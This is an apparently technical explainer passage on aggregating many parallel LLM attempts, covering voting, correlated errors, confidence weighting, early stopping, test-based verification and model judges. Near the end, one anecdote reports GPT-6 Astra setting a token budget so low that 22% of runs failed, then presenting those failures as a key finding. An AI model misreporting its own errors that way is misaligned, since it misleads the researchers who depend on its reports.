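| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Accuracy peaks at nine copies and then falls slowly to 70%, because adding more copies barely improves the vote on the easier questions but still reduces the occasional lucky correct answer on the misconceptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples. In this example, that is true of the easier questions but not of the whole set.

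Suppose the migration question came from this set and the engineer didn't know which kind it was. A five-to-three majority would be right only 59% of the time, less often than a single copy chosen before anyone had seen the votes (65%). Narrow splits are about twice as common on the misconceptions (30% of votes) as on the easier questions (16%), so a narrow split is a sign that the question may be a misconception. Even a unanimous vote of eight would be right only 87% of the time. If every copy really had an independent 65% chance of being right, the five-to-three majority would be right 78% of the time and the unanimous vote 99.3%.

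The engineer doesn't know the real proportions, but might be able to estimate them from past migrations with known outcomes, if the shop has kept records of enough of them.

### The effective number of votes

The copies in this example are independent on any one question but correlated across the whole set. To see this, pick a question at random and run two copies on it. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.475. If knowing that one copy was right told us nothing about the other, the figure would be 0.65² = 0.4225. The difference, 0.0525, is the covariance, and it equals the variance of the copies' success rate from question to question. Dividing by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result gives the correlation:

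ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)) = 0.0525 / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.23

Here *θ* is a copy's chance of being right on a particular question, and *s* is its average over all questions. Since each result is either right or wrong, the correlation between successes is also the correlation between errors.

The effective number of votes follows from the variance of the share of copies that are right. With *N* copies there are *N* variances to add up and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each of them *ρ* times as large as a variance. Dividing the sum by *N*² gives

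Var(share right) = s(1 − s) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Independent copies would have a variance of *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*. The correlated copies are therefore as informative, in this one respect, as a smaller number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the example, five copies count as 2.6 votes and eleven as 3.3, and the total can't exceed 1/*ρ*, or 4.3, however many copies vote. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, because five people from one household give a pollster less information than five strangers do.

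Bay and Yearick estimated *ρ* at between 0.41 and 0.61 across the problems in two mathematics tests, using logs with 10,000 attempts per problem. For estimating a model's average score, 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information as two independent attempts, so adding problems improves the estimate more than adding attempts. They also checked for correlation within a single problem by testing whether a model's success rate on it shifted between five separate sessions. This correlation was about 0.0007, small enough to ignore, as expected, since rerunning the same prompt produces new draws from the same set of probabilities.

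The formula is easy to misuse because it measures how precisely the copies estimate an average, not how often their majority is right. In the worked example, the effective number of votes keeps rising after nine copies, while accuracy falls. *ρ* also doesn't determine whether voting helps. Suppose that every copy is certain to be right on 30% of questions, and that on the other 70% each copy independently has a 50% chance of being right. A single copy again scores 65% and *ρ* is again 0.23, so for every *N* the effective number of votes is the same as in the worked example. But any odd number of copies now scores 65%, because their majority is right half the time on the uncertain questions.

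This is because the formula uses only pairs of copies. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about three voters, where the majority's accuracy also depends on how often all three are right together. On questions with many possible answers, the formula also treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't distinguish a model whose wrong answers are scattered, and so lose the vote, from one whose wrong answers all agree.

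### Weighting the votes by confidence

In a weighted vote, some copies count more than others. Each copy adds its weight to the answer it supports, and the answer with the largest total wins. The weight might come from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or from asking the model how likely its answer is to be right.

Good weights would make voting much more accurate. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* describes a hypothetical oracle that gives correct answers twice the weight of wrong ones. If each of five copies is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the plain majority is right 68% of the time. With the oracle's weights, two correct copies can outvote three wrong ones, and the vote is right 91% of the time.

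Actually weighting the votes has helped much less. In 2022 Wang and colleagues weighted each solution by its probability, adjusted for length, and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. PaLM had assigned similar probabilities to all the solutions, so the weights were nearly equal. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods with eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

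One explanation is that mistaken copies are as certain as correct ones. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred the option letter it had just chosen to the next best letter. Even among copies that disagreed with the most common answer, the median preference was more than 700 million to one. By the time a copy writes its answer, its reasoning has already committed it to that answer. Confidence partly predicted which questions the model would get right, but it did not distinguish correct copies from wrong ones on the same question, which is the only comparison that matters in a vote.

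What a confidence signal predicts can also change with the settings. In one of Althoubi's models, a high probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when reasoning was on. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that confidence signals often fail on difficult problems, although it proposes another signal that may do better. Althoubi did not test methods that discard doubtful copies before the vote, so those may still work. But before weighting the eight reviews by how confident they sound, an engineer would need evidence from similar reviews that the confident ones are more often right.

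### When to stop sampling

If early copies agree, running the rest may be a waste. The simplest rule is to stop when the remaining copies can no longer change the result. With eight copies and two possible verdicts, that happens as soon as one verdict has five votes.

Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, stops earlier by estimating whether the leader will stay ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out the rule. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the votes for the two most common answers, and let *θ* be the leader's true share of the votes that go to either of them. Starting from the assumption that every value of *θ* is equally likely, the votes turn this into a Beta distribution:

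θ ~ Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

Sampling stops once the probability that *θ* exceeds one half passes a threshold. With a 95% threshold, three identical answers in a row are not quite enough (93.8%), but four are (96.9%). At five votes to three the probability is only 75%, so the engineer would have to run more copies.

Checking the votes after every new copy gives a chance lead many opportunities to cross the threshold. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules that account for repeated checking. One certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, and another that it is the single most common answer. Simpler rules end the vote once the leading answer has stayed the same for a while.

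All of these rules save computing, but none makes the winning answer more likely to be right. The Beta rule would stop after four identical answers whether they were right or wrong. Bahuguna tested a rule that took eight answers, accepted the most common one if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise ran the full vote of 64. With Qwen, this rule scored 36.8% using an average of 40 answers per question, compared with 36.9% for always using 64. But even on the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

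*CGES* (2025) aims at correctness more directly by using confidence scores to estimate the probability that each answer is right. It stops sampling when one answer's probability passes a threshold. Its guarantee depends on how accurate those probabilities are, so it has the same difficulty as confidence weights.

Stopping early can also take longer. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) notes that most such methods run copies in small batches and wait for each batch to finish. It proposes starting all the copies together and cutting off the unpromising ones partway through. None of this matters much for the engineer, whose eight copies have already finished, but an overnight job that reviews hundreds of changes would benefit more.

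### Varying the prompts

A natural remedy for copies that share a mistaken approach is to give them different ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in AIMO 3, the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition. Entrants had five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The baseline system ran eight copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b on each problem with identical prompts at *T* = 1. It stopped when four agreed, and gave more weight to copies whose token predictions were more certain. Over 21 runs it solved an average of 39.3 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

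Nitarach then wrote three alternative prompts, which told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it.

| Prompts given to the eight copies | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All original (average of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternative | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
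| All small cases | 37 |
| All work backwards | 39 |
| All classify first | 36 |

Any benefit from mixing the prompts was too small to see. All three mixtures were within one standard deviation of the baseline average, and the table has only one run of each. That is too little evidence for Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity made performance worse. A single run can be misleading because results vary between runs. With another prompt, which told the model to write code first, the model solved 41 problems the first time, then 38 and 34. The model also did somewhat worse with the alternative prompts on their own, so a mixture had to gain enough from diversity to make up for weaker attempts.

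The choice of model mattered much more. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 31 problems on average with eight copies. Running 32 copies lowered the score to 26, because the time limit was fixed and each copy had less time to think.

A better way of choosing among the answers could still have raised the score. The competition's hosts estimated that gpt-oss-120b would solve about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in twenty attempts, roughly six more than the baseline vote. Nitarach attributes a six-point gap to selection but measures it from the best run, which solved 42, making the gap only 3.5. Even the six-point gap from the baseline is larger than the loss from voting, because twenty attempts will sometimes include a right answer that eight attempts would have missed.

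Nitarach explains the failure of the varied prompts by saying that the copies' errors were already uncorrelated, and supports this with 19 estimates of the correlation on individual problems, all of them negative. These estimates are an artefact of the formula. For a problem on which *v* of *N* copies were right, it is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)], with p̂ = v/N

The numerator simplifies:

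(v/N) × [(v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N] = (v/N) × (v − N) / (N(N − 1)) = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1)

Dividing by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) leaves

ρ̂ = −1 / (N − 1)

The number of correct copies cancels out, so the result depends only on the number of votes. It is −0.5 for three votes, −0.25 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. These are the values Nitarach reports for those numbers of copies. The paper's other two values, −0.167 and −0.100, match the formula for seven and eleven votes, presumably because some attempts returned no answer and so cast no vote.

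The error comes from estimating the average and the correlation from the same few votes. If four out of eight copies were right, each correct copy has only three correct ones among the other seven, which looks like negative correlation. Bay and Yearick also show that the true correlation can't be negative if an operator can keep adding copies without limit.

Nitarach may still be right that the attempts at each problem were independent, because separate runs of one prompt normally are. But even when runs are independent, the same wrong answer can be the most likely one for every copy. A different prompt would help only if it changed which answer was most likely.

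Agreement among copies might be stronger evidence when they use different methods. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* alternates between solutions that reason in words and solutions that write a program, and can stop when one of each kind gives the same answer. The paper treats such agreement as very strong evidence. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, where a slip in mental calculation and a bug in a program rarely produce the same number. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both solutions had misread the problem in the same way.

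### Mixing models

Different models don't share weights, so their errors should be less alike than those of copies of one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much less alike they are. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

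The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. The first five models accounted for 90% of that. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Weighting the models by their accuracy hardly helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

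The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%, a difference of two pairs out of 1,000. The panel tied on eleven pairs. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Comparing the panel with the best model slightly understates the benefit of voting, though, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so voting gained 4.5 points on average over picking a model at random. Some of the answers counted as shared errors may also be reasonable readings of sentences on which the human labellers disagreed.

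Models from different companies can be almost interchangeable on some questions. Zhang asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek every day whether to buy or sell certain large American stocks. When all three gave a recommendation for the same stock in a calm market, they all advised buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while Zhang calculates that independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. The data cover nine months and 24 stocks, mostly in technology, so the exact figures may not carry over to other markets. But they show that models from several companies can share a bias, which a vote among them will not remove.

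In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) are more positive about mixing models. They ran teams of up to 30 agents and measured the variety of their answers as an effective number, 2 raised to the power of the entropy, so thirty agents split evenly between two answers would count as two. On multiple-choice questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly identical answers before they had any contact, and adding copies produced almost no new ones. Letting the copies read one another's answers did not help. Of the changes the researchers tried, only combining Qwen, Llama and Ministral models got past this limit.

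Copies of one model did better on arithmetic problems with free-form answers. The variety of their answers kept increasing slowly as the team grew, and the fitted curve puts 30 separate copies at about five effective answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also state that separate samples have a correlation of zero by construction, so 30 copies count as 30. Both statements can be true because the copies don't influence one another but all draw from the same small set of likely answers.

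Adding a different model to the vote can contribute the right answer or a new mistake, and a much weaker model will make the vote less accurate on average. A new model helps most when it is about as accurate as the existing one and makes mistakes on different questions. An operator can check both conditions on a few hundred past questions with known answers.

### Varying the context

When every copy runs on the same model, the main thing left to vary is each copy's context. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how similar copies can be when their contexts match. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model began working together on a computer game at the same moment. Each could create a branch (a separate line of work in the project's code) and give it any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In another, several agents that were asked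 to write a short story on any subject independently submitted one called "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

A branch has no correct name, so the 60% vote share for "mvp-game-loop" was evidence only of the model's habits. The agreement among the five copies that approved the migration could also reflect habit. When many answers are possible, unrelated agents are unlikely to choose the same one by chance, but copies of one model may do so because they all find it the most natural. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be the same model, but this is a forecast and not a measured result.

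Giving copies different material can add facts that repeated sampling can't. If the engineer assigns one copy to the billing code, another to the database logs and a third to the customer-facing pages, the group is more likely to find a problem than eight copies that all start from the migration script. But a plain vote wastes most of this benefit, because if only one copy has seen the file that matters, the other seven will outvote it.

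## Testing the rival conclusions against outside evidence

If only one copy finds the billing problem, it loses the vote, but the engineer can still learn whether it is right by running the billing job on a migrated duplicate of the database. This kind of check is a verifier, which is something outside the copies' opinions that can test an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a source document. Its result depends on the answer itself, not on how many copies proposed it, so it can identify a correct answer that only one copy gave.

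A perfect verifier would close the selection gap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a small Llama model produced at least one right answer on 98% of competition mathematics problems, but majority voting chose the right answer on 43%, a gap of about 55 points. Real verifiers make mistakes, and how much they help depends mostly on how often they accept a wrong answer.

### Forms of outside evidence

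For code, the usual verifier is a test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test can catch only errors in what it checks. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied programs for factory controllers, which read their sensors and set their outputs in short, repeated cycles. Of 157 programs that misbehaved, 98 gave the right outputs in the last cycle, so a test that checked only that cycle would have passed them. Similarly, a test that checks only the finished tables after a migration will miss the four minutes when nobody could place an order.

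For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so one correct proof among hundreds of failures is enough to settle a problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) relied on this when it gave five AI systems 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other systems resolved none. Formal verification separated those two solutions from everything else the systems produced. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

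Most proofs exist only in prose, where checking is less certain. *QED* (2026) used the model GPT-5.5 to check 214 candidate proofs. It accepted 17, and experts later accepted all 17. That is a good record, but the sample is so small that the model's true rate of wrong acceptances could still be about one in six. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

If a candidate contains a number, a program can often recompute it. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, where agents submit solutions to mathematical problems and a Python program calculates each score from the solution rather than using the agent's own account of it. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions, and proves for a simple case with two possible answers that the final choice improves as the verifier gets better at rejecting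 wrong ones. For the migration, the disputed number is how long the customer table stays locked, which the engineer can time on a duplicate.

When a copy cites a file or a web page, the easiest check is to open it. The passage has to be there, support the claim, and be current. A billing script that reads the old column can be harmless if the shop retired the script last year. If the database keeps a log of queries, the log will show whether anything still reads the column.

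### A test that separates the candidates

A test helps the engineer choose between the copies' conclusions only if those conclusions predict different results. All eight copies would expect the migration script to finish without an error, so seeing it finish does not help the engineer choose between them. The engineer should have the copies write down their predictions before the test, because a copy that sees the result first can reinterpret its conclusion to fit.

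| Trial on a duplicate of the database | Five approving copies | Two copies that object over billing | Copy that objects over locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the script to the end | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Run the billing job after the script | Succeeds | Fails | No prediction |
| Place simulated orders while the script runs | Orders go through | No prediction | Orders stall for several minutes |

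The billing trial needs a control run on an unmigrated duplicate. If the job fails there too, perhaps because it can't reach the payment system from the duplicate, its failure after the migration is no evidence against the script. If the job reads the old column only for customers who receive paper invoices, the duplicate must include some of those customers. The ordering trial needs a full-size customer table, because a lock that lasts minutes on millions of rows may last a fraction of a second on a small sample.

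If the billing job fails in one trial but the orders go through in the other, two of the objectors were right and the third was wrong, which a vote on "ship" or "don't ship" could not have shown.

When the candidates are programs, a system can automatically search for tests that tell them apart. In *BACE* (2026), a model sees two candidate programs and the tests that both pass, then writes a script to generate inputs on which the programs might differ. The system runs both programs on these inputs. When the outputs differ, it records the input as two tests, each with one program's output as the expected result. At least one of the two tests must be wrong, and the system uses other evidence about the tests and programs to work out which.

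*TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also looks for tests that some candidates pass and others fail. If a round produces none, the system records what it tried and tries something else in the next round. With four agents proposing fixes for software bugs, this method chose a correct fix 84.2% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the next-best selection method and 79.2% for a single agent. When He and colleagues instead chose the candidate that passed the most tests, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The candidates came from different agents. Copies of one agent tend to be more alike, so there might be fewer differences for such tests to detect.

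### Choosing among parallel patches

*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the engineer's situation, because all its candidates came from one model. The researchers ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B eight times on each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) has fixed the bug. In each run, the agent wrote a patch and two kinds of tests, one to expose the bug and one to check that nothing else had broken.

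The system then ran every run's tests on every run's patch. If *B*_ij is the share of run *j*'s bug tests that patch *i* passes, and *R*_ij is the share of run *j*'s other tests that it passes, the patch's score is

score(i) = (1/8) Σ_j (0.3 B_ij + 0.7 R_ij)

and the system submits the patch with the highest score. The heavier weight on *R* reflects the judgment that breaking working code is the costlier mistake.

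*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used agent-written tests to select patches for the same 500 tasks, with sixteen runs of two weaker models. The middle column below gives the accuracy of the selected patches.

| Model | Runs | One run | Chosen by tests | Pass@k | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 81.6% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 51.4% | 17.8 points |
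| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 16.6 points |

For Qwen3.5-27B, all eight runs solved 234 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 92, so the choice of run mattered on only the remaining 174. Picking a run at random would have been right on about 60% of those, and the system was right on about 82%. The tests don't account for all of the improvement, because a rule that ignored them and took the first patch in order of size already scored 72.4% on all 500 tasks.

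This accuracy took a lot of computation. A typical run used 6.2 million input tokens, so eight attempts at one bug used roughly 50 million. Bahrami and colleagues estimate that the whole benchmark took at most about 7,500 hours of graphics-processor time, or 15 hours per bug. The selection step added 21,635 test-suite runs, about 44 per bug. The researchers suggest using less computation on easy bugs, since any of the eight patches would have worked for the 234 bugs that every run solved, but they haven't tested a rule for recognising those bugs in advance.

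Tests aren't always the better way to choose a patch. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to choose among eight patches from GPT-5.4 nano and reached 76.4%, against a pass@8 of 79.0%, at about $1.10 per task. The models and agents differ too much for a fair comparison with Bahrami and colleagues. The paper also found that doubling the number of patches to sixteen raised pass@k by only 0.2 points, so the extra patches would have been a poor use of money.

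Chen and colleagues found a similar limit when generating code for factory controllers. They had a model write the tests in a separate context before any code existed. They then generated five candidate programs, repaired those that didn't compile, and used the tests to choose one. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 83.3%, partly because of the repairs. Generating eight candidates used 38.8% more tokens than generating five and didn't improve accuracy.

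### The arithmetic of false passes

Suppose that 20% of the candidates for some problem are right, and that a test passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 190 right ones and 80 wrong ones pass, so a candidate that passes is right 70% of the time. If the problem is harder and only 2% of the candidates are right, the same test passes 19 right ones and 98 wrong ones, so a candidate that passes is right only 16% of the time.

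In general, if a share *p* of candidates are right, and the test passes a share *t* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones, then

share of passing candidates that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of copies doesn't appear in this formula. Running more copies adds right and wrong passes in the same proportion, so it makes a pass more likely to occur but no more likely to be correct. Iyengar gives the chance that a system with *N* copies ends up with a right answer, if it picks at random among the candidates that pass and gives no answer when none do:

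chance of a right answer = [pt / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N], with s = pt + (1 − p)f

| Copies | At least one right (*p* = 20%) | System picks a right one | At least one right (*p* = 2%) | System picks a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 83% | 65% | 15% | 10% |
| 16 | 97% | 70% | 28% | 14% |
| 100 | 100% | 70% | 87% | 16% |

On the harder problem, a hundred copies almost always include a right answer, but the system still submits a wrong one 84% of the time. With a single copy, it would submit a wrong answer only 10% of the time, because usually that copy's answer would not pass. If wrong answers are harmful, the extra copies make things worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this argument early, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when false passes were penalized.

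A stricter test helps far more than extra copies of the agent. On the harder problem, cutting the share of wrong candidates that pass from 10% to 1% raises the share of passing candidates that are correct from 16% to 66%. If the test still passes 10% of wrong candidates but passes every correct one instead of 95% of them, that share rises only to 17%.

Repeating a noisy check and taking the majority result can make a pass weaker evidence that a candidate is right. Suppose a right candidate passes a check 95% of the time. Most wrong candidates never pass, but 15% of them are plausible enough to pass 60% of the time. If 20% of candidates are right, a candidate that passes one try is right 73% of the time. If the system takes the majority of very many tries, nearly every right candidate passes, but so does every plausible wrong one, and a candidate that passes is right only about 63% of the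 time. Iyengar found that repeated checks by model judges had this effect on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

Actual rates are often worse than the 95% and 10% in the example. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 bugs and ran the tests on more than 82,000 existing patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 85.9% and 66.8%. If 20% of candidate patches were correct, a patch that passed either model's tests would be correct only a little over half the time. The benchmark leaves out the easiest bugs, so the tests may be more accurate in ordinary work.

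One of those bugs stopped Caddy, a web server, from starting when its settings listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not, so it passed a wrong patch. Its test also required an error message for an empty setting, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a correct patch.

Tests written by people have the same faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, are broken, some because their tests reject correct fixes and others because their tests pass incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. The accuracy figures for parallel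 patches above depend on those tests, so some patches counted as failures may have been correct.

Passing a project's tests is also a lower standard than its maintainers apply. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had actually merged. After METR adjusted for this, they would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some objections were about style, but others were that the patch didn't fix the bug. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

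### Tests written by the same model

A model that misunderstands a task can write the misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the code will then pass. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests catch such faults. They collected faulty programs from five models and had the same models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh context from the task description alone.

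The difference held for all five models, and asking a model to reason step by step didn't remove it. In both conditions, the tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so they mostly reached the faulty lines. They probably missed bugs because they checked for the wrong result. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote after seeing buggy code exposed the bug, while many others passed on the buggy code and would have failed on the corrected version.

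A fresh context removes the influence of the faulty code but doesn't change the weights, which is probably one reason why three quarters of the faults still went undetected. Another is that Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to find. But in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models caught at most about 30% of faults even when given a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

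Tests from other copies help catch mistakes that only one copy made. Bahrami and colleagues reached 75.2% accuracy by scoring each patch on all the runs' tests. They estimated that scoring each patch only on its own run's tests would have given 69.2%, barely above the average for a single run. But if all eight copies wrongly believe that this database can drop a column without locking the table, none of them has a reason to write a test that places orders during the migration.

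The engineer should therefore have the tests written from the requirements before any copy sees the script and, where possible, take the inputs and expected results from another source. For the billing job, last month's invoices would make good expected results. A different model can also suggest tests, and a person should read the few that the decision depends on.

### When several candidates pass or no check exists

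Several incompatible candidates may pass every test. In Bahrami and colleagues' experiment, at least two different patches tied for the best score on 304 of 495 tasks, and the system submitted the shortest. Choosing by length does no harm if the tied patches behave alike. A system can check by looking for an input that makes their outputs differ, as *BACE* does. If it finds one, the requirements should determine which output is right, but sometimes they don't. The Caddy bug report, for example, didn't cover the order of addresses or empty settings. Someone responsible for the software then has to decide what it should do.

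Comparing candidates can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right output. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) runs programs written for the same task on the same generated inputs and treats differences in their outputs as a sign of error. As with votes, agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. The paper also warns that a model's code may look better on inputs the same model generated, and suggests taking inputs from elsewhere.

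Another way is to test what a candidate conclusion implies. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) does this for research-level mathematics by checking whether a proposed solution helps a model answer related questions whose answers are known. The engineer could test the claim "no other program reads the old column" in a similar way. No single test can confirm the claim, but if it is true, a month of query logs will show no unfamiliar program reading that column. A clean log wouldn't prove the claim, because a tax report that reads the column might run only in January, but a single read by an unfamiliar program would refute it.

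## Having a model read the candidates and decide

When no test can settle a disagreement, the engineer can give the eight reviews to another model call and ask it to decide. Unlike a vote, this call can weigh the reasons behind each verdict. If two reviews quote the line of the billing job that reads the old column, and the other six never mention billing, a careful reader would probably side with the two.

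The simplest version is a judge, which picks one candidate and returns it unchanged. An aggregator writes a new answer, either from the copies' final answers alone or after reading their trajectories, which show what each copy read and did. A judge can't beat pass@k, because if every copy is wrong, its pick is wrong too. An aggregator can correct a mistake that all the copies made, but it can also introduce an error into an answer that one of them got right.

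Final answers take little compute to read, but they can hide how a copy reached its conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. The model set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating. An aggregator that read only the write-up would see the failures presented as a finding. It could notice the budget problem if it also read the trajectory.

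### Deliberation over shortened trajectories

In HeavySkill, which Wang and colleagues tested on GPT-5 and other models, 8 or 16 copies of one model first solve a problem separately. The system then shortens their trajectories to fit into one context, shuffles them so that no copy has a fixed place, and numbers them "Thinker #1", "Thinker #2" and so on. By default, the same model then reads the collection.

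The prompt asks this reader to summarise the thinkers' reasoning, analyse where they differ and work out which of them is correct. It warns that the most common answer is often right, but that the right one may come from very few thinkers or from none. The reader may solve the problem afresh only if it concludes that all of them are wrong. Wang and colleagues ran this second stage four times per problem and averaged the results, shown here as "deliberation":

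| Model and test | Copies | One copy | Vote | Deliberation | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BeyondAIME | 16 | 70.1% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BeyondAIME | 8 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude 4.5, BeyondAIME | 8 | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 4.5, HMMT | 16 | 69.4% | 80.0% | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 16 | 76.1% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
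| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 16 | 85.6% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 97.5% |

For GPT-5 on BeyondAIME, deliberation cut the selection gap from 18 points to 8.5. Claude did better with a vote than with deliberation on the same test, but the difference was less than three problems out of 100 and could be chance. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, did better with a vote on all three mathematics tests it took. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to a ceiling effect, since some models already score above 90% on the easiest test, but Claude was far from a ceiling on BeyondAIME.

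The voting results in this study are also erratic. A vote among eight copies of GPT-5 scored 67.0% on BeyondAIME, below the 69.9% average for one copy, so some of deliberation's lead over voting may come from unlucky votes. Luck in the voting is less likely to explain deliberation's 12-point lead over a single copy.

GPT-OSS-20B also did better with deliberation than with voting when the copies could run Python code, scoring 85.7% on HMMT against 73.3% for a vote among four copies. But deliberation had scored about the same without Python, so its lead came from the vote scoring lower with Python. For Qwen3-32B with Python, the vote still won on one of two tests, 83.3% to 80.0%.

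The benefit depends on the task. On olympiad problems with short answers, deliberation raised Kimi K2's score from 69.1% to 77.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 69.7% to 69.2%. (The paper's text gives the score after deliberation as 85.5%, but in its table that is the share of problems on which at least one of four second-stage answers was right.) On Arena-Hard, which scores open-ended chat, all five models did slightly worse after deliberation.

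Wang and colleagues also state that the best of the four deliberated answers beat pass@k in nearly half of their trials, which would mean the reader often solved problems that no copy had. Their table of mathematics and science results shows only one clear case of this. On the olympiad problems, at least one of Kimi K2's deliberated answers was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its original attempts. So a reader can find an answer that every copy missed, but not reliably.

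### An aggregator that searches the trajectories

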